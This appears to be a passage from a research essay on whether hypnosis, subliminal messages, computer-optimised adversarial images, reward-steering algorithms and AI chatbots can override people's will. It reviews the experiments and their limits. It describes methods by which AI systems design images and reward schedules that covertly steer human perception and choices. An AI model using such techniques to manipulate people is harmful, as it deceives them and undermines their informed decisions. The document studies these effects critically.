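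Levitt, Baker and Fish (1990), in *Some conditions of compliance and resistance among hypnotic subjects*, tentatively conclude that a small number of people were coerced, a larger number were not, and the result was unclear for many others. Lynn and colleagues reply that turning down a large bribe is an excellent way for people to show that they are superb hypnotic subjects. They add that nobody seems to have checked whether people believed they would get the money.

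Lynn's laboratory asked hypnotised people to imagine each suggested movement vividly but not to make it. Highly suggestible people often moved anyway and said afterwards that they had tried their best not to. In *Goal-directed fantasy, hypnotic susceptibility, and expectancies*, highly suggestible people moved more than less suggestible people and reported less control. Suggestible people who imagined the same things without hypnosis felt just as absorbed but kept still, so vivid imagination can't be the whole reason the hypnotised people moved. Simulators moved less than hypnotised people, so the movements probably weren't just an act, although simulators also had different ideas about what a good subject would do.

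Lynn's group tested how much such ideas matter by changing them. Before the session, an assistant told some people that good hypnotic subjects can resist suggestions, and told others that good subjects can't. What they were told strongly affected whether they resisted. People who felt a close rapport with the hypnotist tended to seek a compromise between the hypnotist's request to resist and what they believed good subjects do. Those with less rapport mostly followed what they had heard about good subjects.

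Spanos and two colleagues published a similar experiment in 1985, with a more striking result. They divided highly suggestible people into four groups before giving them four suggestions for movements and asking them to resist. They told one group that deeply hypnotised people can become fully involved in a suggestion and still resist it. This group resisted 95% of the suggestions and said they had stayed in control. The experimenters told another group that deeply hypnotised people can't resist, told a third that nobody knows, and gave the fourth no information. People in these three groups responded to most of the suggestions and said they couldn't stop themselves. All four groups said they were about equally involved in what they were imagining.

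A single sentence about hypnosis therefore seems to have had a larger effect than a $100 bribe. Hypnosis had not removed the ability of people like these to resist, because nearly all of them resisted when they thought a good subject could. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that suggestions trigger actions directly. It fits the role account best, although cold control and Hilgard's theory are also compatible with it, since neither requires hypnotised people to lose control of their actions.

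The psychologist Auke Tellegen objected to reading the result as evidence that people who fail to resist don't really want to. He argued that someone can sincerely try to keep his arm still while following a broader plan to experience hypnosis fully, which includes being unable to keep it still. Lynn and colleagues largely accept this. So a person who says "I tried and couldn't" may be telling the truth about his experience, even though he would have succeeded if he had understood the task differently.

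The Spanos experiment is less reassuring about the people who believed they couldn't resist. A man who wrongly believes a door is locked, and so never tries the handle, stays in the room just as if it were. If a hypnotist can make people helpless by telling them they are, that is real influence, even though a better-informed person could ignore it. But it would depend on a false belief about themselves that someone else could correct, and it is unclear whether it would last if they had a good reason to test that belief.

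People had no such reason in these experiments. The suggestions were for harmless arm movements that nobody objected to making, and people tried to resist because the experimenters asked them to or offered them money, not because the movements conflicted with their values. Someone who fails to hold his arm still at an experimenter's request might easily refuse to empty his bank account. The experiments therefore don't meet the first condition for override, that the person would refuse the act on reflection, and they aren't direct evidence of what would happen if it were met.

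The groups were also small, and the most informative experiments come from two laboratories that already favoured an explanation based on expectations. Still, the experiments are good evidence that people can feel they have lost control when they haven't, because changing what highly suggestible people believed about hypnosis was enough to let them resist almost every time. They are much weaker evidence that this is true of everybody. Six of Levitt's 12 most suggestible people didn't resist even though they were offered money to do so. Without knowing whether they believed the offer, it is hard to say whether they couldn't resist or preferred not to.

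## Subliminal messages, from the 1957 cinema claim to controlled tests

Hypnotised people generally know that someone is trying to influence them, and can at least try to resist. People can't decide to resist a message they haven't noticed, so a subliminal message might avoid that defence.

### Popcorn and cola

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, an independent market researcher, called a press conference. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he announced that for six weeks that summer he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by almost 58% and cola sales by 18%. Rogers (1992) describes a press release from later that year, which put the audience at 45,699 people and said that the two messages had run on alternate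 nights. Alternating the messages could have made a fair test, since popcorn sales on the cola nights would have provided a baseline. But the release did not name the cinema, and Vicary refused to supply his data.

The claim caused alarm anyway. Brannon and Brock recall in *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy* that Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, feared the device could "break into the deepest and most private parts of the human mind". Vokey reports in *Subliminal Messages*, a textbook chapter, that Britain and Australia banned the technique and the American broadcasters' association forbade its members to use it. The Federal Communications Commission expressed deep concern but left the matter to another agency.

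In January 1958 Vicary flashed his popcorn message at an audience that included members of Congress, according to First Things' *Eat Popcorn*. Vokey reports that Vicary's machine often failed at demonstrations, and that nobody felt compelled to obey even when it worked. An independent company ran a controlled test and found no increase in sales of either product. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme, and nobody called. About 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message, but none guessed correctly. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn message.

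In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file for a patent. Reason quotes him as saying he had only a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful". That is enough to discredit a claim about 45,699 people. Vokey and many others go further and take it as a confession that he had invented the experiment, but he admitted only to having very little data.

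Few people seem to have noticed the admission. By the 1980s over 80% of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising, and roughly 70% of those believed it increased sales. *Subliminal Priming*, a 2018 review of the research, still presents Vicary's percentages as the results of a real experiment.

### The Judas Priest trial

In December 1985 two young men, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, spent an afternoon drinking beer, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, an album by the heavy metal band Judas Priest. They then went to a church playground and shot themselves. Belknap died at once, and Vance survived with severe injuries to his face. Their families sued the band and its record company, claiming that the words "do it" were hidden in one of the songs and had prompted the shootings.

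A judge in Reno, Nevada, heard the case without a jury in 1990. Howard Shevrin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, testified that the message could have contributed to the suicide. Others doubted that there was any message. When a local reporter asked 12 people in the courtroom whether they could hear the words, two said yes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

The judge ruled for the band because the families had not proved that it put the words on the record on purpose. UDaily, a University of Delaware news service, reports that he also found no proof that a hidden message had caused the shootings. Vokey, who testified for the defence, mentions only the finding on intent. Brannon and Brock add that the judge thought the words were on the record, but by accident. They complain that his verdict left open whether such words can cause deaths.

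The judge also held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect subliminal messages, because listeners cannot reject what they do not know they are hearing. This reasoning assumes that an unnoticed message affects people much as a noticed one does. Even if it did, the words "do it" don't specify an action.

The families had also alleged that the album contained messages recorded backwards. Vokey and his colleague Don Read had already tested such messages in 1985. Listeners could tell a singer's sex from a song played backwards, but little else unless someone told them beforehand what they would hear. The meaning of the messages had no effect on the listeners' behaviour.

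### Self-help tapes

By the early 1990s companies were selling about $50 million worth of subliminal self-help tapes a year. Buyers heard music or ocean waves, which supposedly covered spoken sentences such as "My ability to remember and recall is increasing daily". One manufacturer claimed that an hour-long tape could deliver 85,000 suggestions, which is about 24 a second. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Merikle analysed a collection of these tapes with a spectrograph, which displays the frequencies in a recording, and found no trace of speech.

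A tape with no detectable speech might still help people who believe in it. To separate the effect of the message from the effect of belief, Anthony Greenwald and three colleagues gave tapes to 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem (*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, 1991). People used the tapes for a month as the manufacturers recommended, but some who thought they had a memory tape actually had a self-esteem tape, and vice versa.

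The experiment therefore had four groups. Suppose that everyone's memory score rises by some amount *g* over the month, whichever tape they use. Call the effect of a hidden memory message *m* and the effect of expecting a better memory *e*. If these effects simply add up, the average gain in memory in each group should be:

| What the tape contained | Label: memory | Label: self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
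| Memory messages | *g + m + e* | *g + m* |
| Self-esteem messages | *g + e* | *g* |

The average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row is *m*, the effect of the message. The average of the left column minus the average of the right column is *e*, the effect of the label. The same method works for self-esteem. If the researchers had given everyone a correctly labelled tape, as the manufacturers do, they would have measured only the sum *g + m + e* and could not have told whether the message contributed anything.

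The messages did not have their claimed effects. Everyone's memory and self-esteem improved somewhat, whichever tape they had used. More than a third of participants believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says*, a 1990 report on this research, says that people with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as people with "memory" tapes to say their self-esteem had improved. A company could therefore collect many sincere testimonials for a tape whose messages don't work.

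Greenwald's group called the general improvement a placebo effect. But everyone in the experiment had a tape, so the experiment could not measure how much people would have improved without one. They may have done better because they were taking the tests for a second time.

Merikle and Skanes (1992), in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, added a control group that used no tapes. They recruited overweight women who believed that subliminal tapes might work, and weighed them every week for five weeks. One group listened to commercial weight-loss tapes, another to similar tapes without the messages, and the third to none. All three lost about the same amount of weight, so the tapes did not produce even a placebo effect. Merikle and Skanes suggest that taking part had made the women more conscious of their weight.

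These people wanted the tapes to work and used them for weeks, so the tapes had a fair chance. However, the experiments tested commercial tapes, whose messages may have been too faint for anyone to perceive, even unconsciously. The company turns the voice down and covers it with much louder music. Both sounds reach the ear together, and the listener may have no way to separate them.

### What masked words can do

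Subliminal messages are more likely to work when they are visual, because an experimenter can show a word clearly but very briefly. Psychologists distinguish two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, a person says she is only guessing what she saw. Below the objective threshold, which is lower, her guesses are no better than chance. Between the two thresholds, people take in more than they think they do. In 1898 Boris Sidis held up cards so far away that people saw only a blur or a spot, yet they named the characters on them more often than they would have by chance.

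Vokey argues that a stimulus below the objective threshold has no effect at all, and that Vicary's messages were far below it. He says they lasted a third of a millisecond, though Scientific American gives three milliseconds.

In 1996 Greenwald, Sean Draine and Richard Abrams published a method for producing subliminal effects reliably. According to the University of Washington, more than 300 volunteers judged whether names on a screen were male or female, or whether words were pleasant or unpleasant. Just before each name or word, another word, called a prime, flashed up between two strings of 15 consonants, which hid it. Sometimes the prime matched the word that followed, as when one female name preceded another.

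At their own pace, people answered in five or six tenths of a second and made mistakes about 5% of the time. When they had to answer in four tenths of a second, errors rose sharply if the prime did not match the second word, so they must have processed some of the prime's meaning. But the effect appeared only when the second word followed the prime within about a tenth of a second. Greenwald concluded that unconscious thought is "pretty dumb but fast", and that even a two-word message such as "Eat popcorn" is too complex for it.

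Later experiments suggest that the time limit is not so strict. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, flashed familiar logos such as McDonald's for 17 milliseconds and then asked people whether a string of letters was a real word. When a brand's name followed within a third of a second, people recognised it 55 milliseconds faster after its own logo than after another one. After five seconds, they were still about 25 milliseconds faster. They recognised related words such as "hamburger" faster only at the shortest interval. Muscarella's group calls these logos "minimally conscious", so some people may have partly seen them, but a second experiment also found effects from logos that people weren't conscious of seeing.

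A subliminal message that helps people recognise a word slightly faster may not make them buy anything. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999), in *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, make the best case that subliminal images can also affect preferences and behaviour. In a 1980 experiment they cite, people saw irregular polygons for one millisecond, five times each. They could not later tell which shapes they had seen, but they preferred them to new shapes 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another experiment, graduate students thought less of their own research ideas after being shown a subliminal image of their supervisor scowling.

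Epley and colleagues knew of only a handful of experiments on behaviour. In one, published in 1996 by John Bargh and two colleagues, a computer flashed photographs of black or white faces at white volunteers during a tedious task, then displayed a false message that their work had been lost. Judges who watched the recordings thought those who had been shown black faces reacted with more hostility. The effect would be disturbing, though it depends on a stereotype the volunteers already held.

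### Thirsty people and iced tea

*Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) gave Vicary's idea some support for the first time in years. The researchers flashed the name "Lipton Ice", an iced tea, 25 times while people worked on a visual task. A comparison group saw the meaningless string "Npeic Tol" instead. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between the iced tea and a mineral water. The flashed name made people more likely to choose the tea, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers used a salty sweet to make half the participants thirsty and found the same pattern.

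Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, point out that the name was on the screen for 23 milliseconds, long enough for some people to read it. Karremans's group had tested whether people could see the name, but on different participants.

To avoid these problems, Bermeitinger's group designed two new logos for dextrose pills, flashed one of them for 10 milliseconds at a time during a computer game, and afterwards tested whether each player could recognise it. They also flashed the German word for "concentration". During breaks, the players could eat pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Only tired players ate more of the brand they had unknowingly seen. The experiment measured what people consumed, but it had only 61 players.

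An unbranded picture can also affect how much people drink. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that subliminal smiles made thirsty people pour and drink more, while frowns made them pour and drink less. Their reported feelings did not change. In 2018, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* reported a similar result with happy and angry faces.

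The effects are usually small. In *Who does Red Bull give wings to*, a 2015 online experiment with about 140 people, those who were shown a flash of the words "Red Bull" rated their intention to drink it at 3.41 on average, compared with 2.57 for those who saw the letters scrambled. The correlation was .19, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the Red Bull group would have about a 61% chance of giving a higher rating than someone from the other group. The researchers could not control how long the words stayed on people's own screens, so some participants may have noticed them.

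Knowing about the technique may be enough to stop it from working. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Thijs Verwijmeren and his colleagues tested 173 students with the names of two soft drinks. They warned some of the students that a subliminal message was coming and could affect their behaviour, and the warning protected those students. Perhaps people who expect a trick are more wary if they suddenly like one of the drinks. If this result holds up, people can partly defend themselves against a message they can't see, contrary to what the Reno judge assumed.

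### Failed replications and doubtful measurements

The most direct recent test of drink-brand priming found no effect in the people who should have been easiest to influence. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, Huestegge's 2024 conference poster, reports two experiments. The first, with 230 participants, some thirsty and some not, gave some hints of an effect. The second, with 146 very thirsty people, found none. This is good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. If the two groups were equal in size, a study with 146 people would miss an effect as large as Red Bull's about a third of the time.

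It's hard to know how many other failures remain unpublished. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, so the average of the published results probably overstates the effect. Brannon and Brock had already described the usual sequence as a drama in three acts, in which someone observes an effect in the field, someone else demonstrates it in a laboratory, and then nobody can reproduce it.

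A related experiment gives more reason for caution. In the same article as the experiment with faces, Bargh's group reported that people walked more slowly to the lift after working with words about old age, such as "retired". These words were visible, but Epley and colleagues cited the result as evidence that people can act on unconscious influences. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts 12 published studies of the effect by 2012. A meta-analysis at that time would have predicted an effect size anywhere from −0.1 to 1.0 in the next study, so the literature gave very little idea of how strong the effect was. Independent researchers who later registered their plans in advance largely failed to reproduce the effect.

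Replication Index argues that several of the earlier studies were really failures. The researchers did not find the original effect, but found one in a particular group of people and published that as a refinement. This criticism could also apply to drink priming, where the effect always seems to need thirst or tiredness. However, Karremans's group found that the effect depended on thirst in two experiments, and in the second they made the participants thirsty themselves. Thirst is also an obvious condition, unlike one that somebody discovers only after searching through the data.

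Researchers also disagree about whether people in these experiments really saw nothing. They usually test this by asking participants to identify the hidden stimulus, but the tests are often short. In a test with 40 guesses, the length Muscarella's group used, someone who can identify the stimulus 60% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of a score that does not differ significantly from guessing. A group's average is more reliable, but a small group given a short test can still look unaware when it isn't.

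*How not to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) argues that too few participants and poor statistical tests can lead researchers to claim unconscious effects that aren't there, and it includes the research team's own past experiments in the criticism. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues raise the same problem in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* (2025), a meta-analysis of hidden words that influence how people process grammar. They add that an unreliable test can hide the connection between how well people see a word and how much it affects them.

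An average effect of zero can hide unconscious effects, because a hidden word might speed up half the participants and slow down the other half by the same amount. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, published in 2025, reanalysed 26 null results from eight studies and concluded that such differences do not explain them.

The simplest effects, such as those on sorting words, have much better support than effects on what people choose. Subliminal messages may influence which drink thirsty people choose, but a few small positive studies and a failed replication aren't enough to establish that they do.

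### Why the effects are small

Brannon and Brock compare subliminal persuasion to getting someone drunk on vodka and tonic without their noticing the vodka. An amount too small to taste will probably be too small to make them drunk. An advertiser who makes a hidden message longer or clearer gives people more to process but also makes it easier to see. Even a very clever persuader would face this trade-off and could not influence anyone with a word that their eyes and brain never registered. Computer-altered images avoid the trade-off because they can stay in full view.

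Even if people perceive a subliminal message, they seem able to process only a little of it. They can register whether a single word is pleasant, but following an instruction requires combining the meanings of several words. In daily life the message also competes with everything else the person sees, hears and thinks. Epley and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments succeeded under nearly perfect conditions, with people sitting at a fixed distance from the screen and looking at the right spot at the right moment.

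A flashed word also doesn't seem to create a new desire. In a 1988 experiment that Epley and colleagues describe, Steven Neuberg flashed words such as "cutthroat" at people before a game in which they could cooperate or compete. People who already tended to compete did so more, but the words did not affect those who preferred to cooperate. Similarly, a thirsty person already wants a drink, and a flashed brand name may only make one option come to mind a little sooner. Even the positive results fall far short of override, because nobody in these experiments did anything they would have refused to do on reflection.

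### The European Union's ban

The European Union has nevertheless banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques. Its AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, covers techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" as well as purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system also aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

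In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission interpreted "subliminal" more broadly than most psychologists do. Its examples include text that flashes past too quickly to notice in a video and speech hidden under other sounds, but also tricks that draw attention away from something in plain view. The Commission says a subliminal technique is not illegal in itself, and a company can break the ban unintentionally if its system has the forbidden effect.

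An AI system that flashed the name of an iced tea at thirsty people would probably be legal, because the harm would be slight even if the trick worked. The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques seems likely to matter more in practice, because such techniques can use messages that people see and understand.

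## Images designed by computer to change what people see

Hypnotists and advertisers mostly tried a few phrases or pictures and kept whatever seemed to work. A computer can test thousands of small changes to a picture and keep those that bring it closer to a chosen effect.

The method comes from research on image-recognition software. An image-recognition neural network takes the colour values of every pixel and assigns a probability to each possible category. Making one pixel slightly redder shifts those probabilities a little. Someone with access to the network can calculate which small changes would raise the probability of "truck", apply them to a photograph of a bear, and repeat until the network labels the bear a truck. An image altered in this way to make a network misclassify it is called an adversarial example. To a person it still looks like a bear, perhaps with some faint noise.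 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, compares such images to visual illusions, except that an algorithm generates them instead of a person crafting them by hand.

Nobody can run these calculations on a living brain, and no volunteer would sit through the thousands of trials that a search needs. But an image that fools one network often fools others, even if they have a different design and learned from different photographs. An attacker can therefore search for images using one network and then try them on another. If some network responds to pictures much as people do, an attacker could use it in the same way to find images to try on people.

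### A slight bias towards the machine's mistake

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) provided early evidence that this could work. People who saw altered pictures only briefly made more mistakes than they did with the originals. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked.

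Researchers showed people two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. They had altered one so that neural networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck. In some rounds people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Both versions obviously showed an omelette, so the real contents could not decide the answer. Asking both questions about the same pair also showed that people weren't simply picking the sharper picture.

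In three experiments of this general kind, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose the version that the networks would have chosen roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Even the smallest alteration, which changed no colour value by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, had a reliable effect. With that alteration, in the experiment with two rival categories, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to design the images made it 85.3% of the time. These rates are what we would see if the alteration decided 4% of the human choices and about 71% of the network's, and a coin toss decided the rest.

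When people were asked what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even with the largest alterations, so an altered picture of an omelette still looked like an omelette and not a cat. The effect appeared when people had almost no other basis for choosing, much as a flashed brand name might influence which of two drinks a thirsty person picks.

Some vision researchers doubt that people and networks share even this much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for how they had chosen the images and the possible answers. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler images and better controls, so this criticism doesn't refute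 their result. But superficial features might still explain it, if a faint hint of fur is enough to make one omelette seem more cat-like than another.

### Changing the animal people report

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a far stronger effect from using a different kind of network as the stand-in. The researchers trained the network by repeatedly attacking it with adversarial examples and teaching it to label them correctly, which makes a network much harder to fool with tiny changes. An attack that still succeeds has to alter something the network cannot easily learn to ignore, and people are apparently more likely to rely on that too.

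The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. When pictures were designed only to disrupt the original category, about 90% of answers did not name it. When they were designed to suggest a particular new category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times between a tenth and eight tenths of a second made little difference to the disruption. When the search started from miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, people still chose the target category 55% of the time.

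The effects in the two studies differ enormously in strength, and the size of the alterations explains only a little of the difference. Veerabadran's group let each colour value change by at most 16 levels out of 255. Gaziv's group limited the total change across the picture. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could not exceed 30. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, a change of that size would alter each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077. This is about 20 levels out of 255, not much more than 16. However, Gaziv's limit also allowed the search to concentrate the change where it mattered most, such as on an animal's face.

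The choice of stand-in matters much more. When Gaziv and colleagues ran the same search with an ordinary network and the same limit on the total change, the resulting images did not move people towards the chosen category at all. The tasks also differed. Veerabadran and colleagues asked questions that the photograph did not answer, so that they could detect a very weak influence. Gaziv's participants only had to say which animal they saw, and the original animal was one of the options.

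It is debatable whether these people were fooled. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that there are no known adversarial examples for human vision in the proper sense, only images that are hard, ambiguous or illusory. If a computer has added cat-like features to a picture of a dog, someone who reports a cat may be describing the new picture accurately. But the alteration was less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, and blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same limit had no effect. The search therefore found an unusually efficient way to change what people see, whether or not the result counts as an adversarial example.

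Even networks trained to resist attacks are imperfect stand-ins for people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that each made two of four such networks confidently disagree, then had 60 people choose between the two answers. Each human answer had to match exactly one of the two networks, so the four were bound to average 50% agreement with people. Each network scored about that on the images that targeted it, which shows only that none was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other networks not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

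The same experiment suggests that such images could affect people more than results so far have shown. The four networks agreed with people on 65% to 72% of the images that targeted other networks, but on only half of those that targeted them. Testing a system with attacks designed for something else can therefore miss many of its weaknesses, and people have faced only attacks designed for networks. Reznik and colleagues note that each person's vision may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because searching for them in an individual is so difficult.

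### Steering choices with rewards

Searches can also target decisions. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice, people saw a smiley face if they had earned a cent and a sad face if they had not. Before each round, a computer system determined whether each square would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

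Training the system directly on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers first trained a network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done a similar task without an adversary. They then trained the system against this network and tested it on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time even though both squares had the same number of rewards.

The system exploited the fact that people never learned what the other square would have given them. It put rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to see them. For people who tended to alternate, it learned to place the other square's rewards just after they had chosen that square, when they were about to switch back. The quality of the stand-in again mattered. A system that had practised on a simple learning algorithm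 achieved only 58% against the network that imitated people.

In another task, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. Without seeing anyone's responses, a system raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by rearranging when the rare shapes appeared.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person could send money to the system, the experimenter tripled it, and the system decided how much to return. A system trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than random repayments would have earned. Another system, trained to make the final earnings equal, reduced the gap between the players, so the method can also serve a benign goal.

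Confidence tricksters have long used early payments to win trust. The trick with the two squares is less familiar, but the people it worked on behaved understandably, because the target square really had paid them more often when they chose it. The system steered them by controlling their rewards and hiding half of the relevant information. That amounts to payment and deception, which the definition of override excludes.

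This kind of steering may be detectable. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference abstract, analyses choices in a similar two-option task and reports that the steering significantly changed only how choices developed after an unrewarded choice. A companion abstract proposes using such patterns to audit systems that control people's rewards.

### Pictures tuned to feelings and brain activity

Researchers have since searched for images that target feelings, individual viewers and activity in chosen parts of the brain. In *MindPilot* (2026), ten people rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and a program used the ratings to generate the next pictures. Over ten steps the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The rise shows that the program could learn from a viewer's answers, which is closer to searching on a person than anything Gaziv's group did. But the participants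 were rating the pictures, and people also rate some ordinary photographs as more pleasant than others.

*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) comes closer to everyday behaviour. The researchers edited photographs to make them less emotionally stirring while keeping their quality. As the title indicates, the edits affected both what people felt and when they disengaged from social media. Stopping a little earlier or later is a change in behaviour, but not one that most people would refuse on reflection.

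Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, trained networks to predict brain activity from pictures and used them to generate images meant to raise or lower the response of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. They showed the images to six new people in a brain scanner. The images meant to raise the response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth. They produced a stronger response than neutral photographs, but not a stronger one than the best ordinary photographs picked out by the same kind of network. The images meant to lower the response did not clearly do so.

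Another attempt had mixed success. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tested images designed to activate particular brain regions in two people. Of the five regions tested, three in one person but only one in the other responded significantly more strongly to their own images than to images designed for other regions. Increasing activity in a brain region is also much less than producing a particular thought, let alone an action.

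If people's weaknesses differ, a search for images that exploit them might work better with a model of the individual viewer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) tried this with images that fall between two categories, such as frog and turtle, where people often disagree. Training a network on a whole group's answers improved its predictions by about 4%. Tuning it further to individuals added about 2%, a modest gain, at least for judgements about ambiguous pictures.

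### Perception and consent

None of these experiments meets the first two conditions for override, because nobody had to do anything they objected to or believed to be harmful. They do much better on the third condition than the hypnosis experiments of Rowland and Young. Gaziv and colleagues compared their images with equally large changes designed by an ordinary network, and Veerabadran and colleagues flipped an alteration left to right, so that it stayed the same size but no longer matched the picture. Gaziv's 60% is a share of answers pooled across viewers and images, so we can't tell from it how many people were susceptible, or whether most were.

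An altered picture could still lead someone to do harm unintentionally, but this would be deception, as in Orne's example of the man who mistakes a gun for a cigarette lighter. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the subtler possibility that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him seem more trustworthy, but they did not test it. They point out that an effect too weak to matter for one person could be reliable across a population. However, their participants had no reason to prefer either picture, whereas many voters already have an opinion of the politician.

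The search found effective images that nobody had found by hand, which is the most important result for the larger question. Vision scientists had generally assumed that changes as small as those in Gaziv's experiment could not alter which animal people see, and random changes of that size don't. Once the network was ready, a single graphics processor could design a hundred such pictures in five minutes. But the researchers had a huge collection of labelled photographs for building their model of human vision, and none of these studies had a model of a person deciding whether to do something he thinks is wrong.

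## AI systems as persuaders and chatbot users who developed delusions

Unlike an altered photograph, a chatbot can answer objections, ask people why they disagree, and adapt its next message to what they say. Researchers have tested AI systems in conversation against some of the best human persuaders they could recruit.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Clark used the word "superpersuasion" about this work. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. A persuader's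 effect is the average final agreement of the people they talked to minus that of the control group, in percentage points (pp), adjusted for initial agreement.

The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a tournament in which 1,154 people competed over 9,475 conversations, and recruited 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best. Another group was made up of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with potential donors or supporters in their careers. In every group except the ordinary members of the public, the best persuader could win £1,000.

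The AI systems included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with instructions to persuade by providing information.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
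| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | | Written instructions | 13.9 |

The figure for the AI systems is the average from the first two experiments. Including the third, which tested the canvassers, lowers it to about 13.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching probably helped slightly less than the table suggests, because the researchers estimated a gain of only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

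No individual did as well as the AI systems either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater. Most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations, so a high personal average could be luck. The statistical model corrects for this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average for their group, which can make a truly gifted persuader look ordinary. But the uncorrected estimates also gave no sign of a person who could match the AI. Only three of 318 were significantly higher than the AI's on the usual test, whereas chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as good as the AI.

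The debaters also seem to have differed very little from one another. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 pp for their individual effects, but this wasn't measured directly. The model's estimate for the debaters was zero, which often means that the data are too noisy to reveal the real differences, so the researchers substituted 0.7, a value pooled from all the groups. The tournament winners probably varied more. The paper gives a 0.09% chance that a new member of that group would beat the AI, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 pp. Even so, exceptional talent seems to have made little difference in these conversations.

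### Speed and the number of claims

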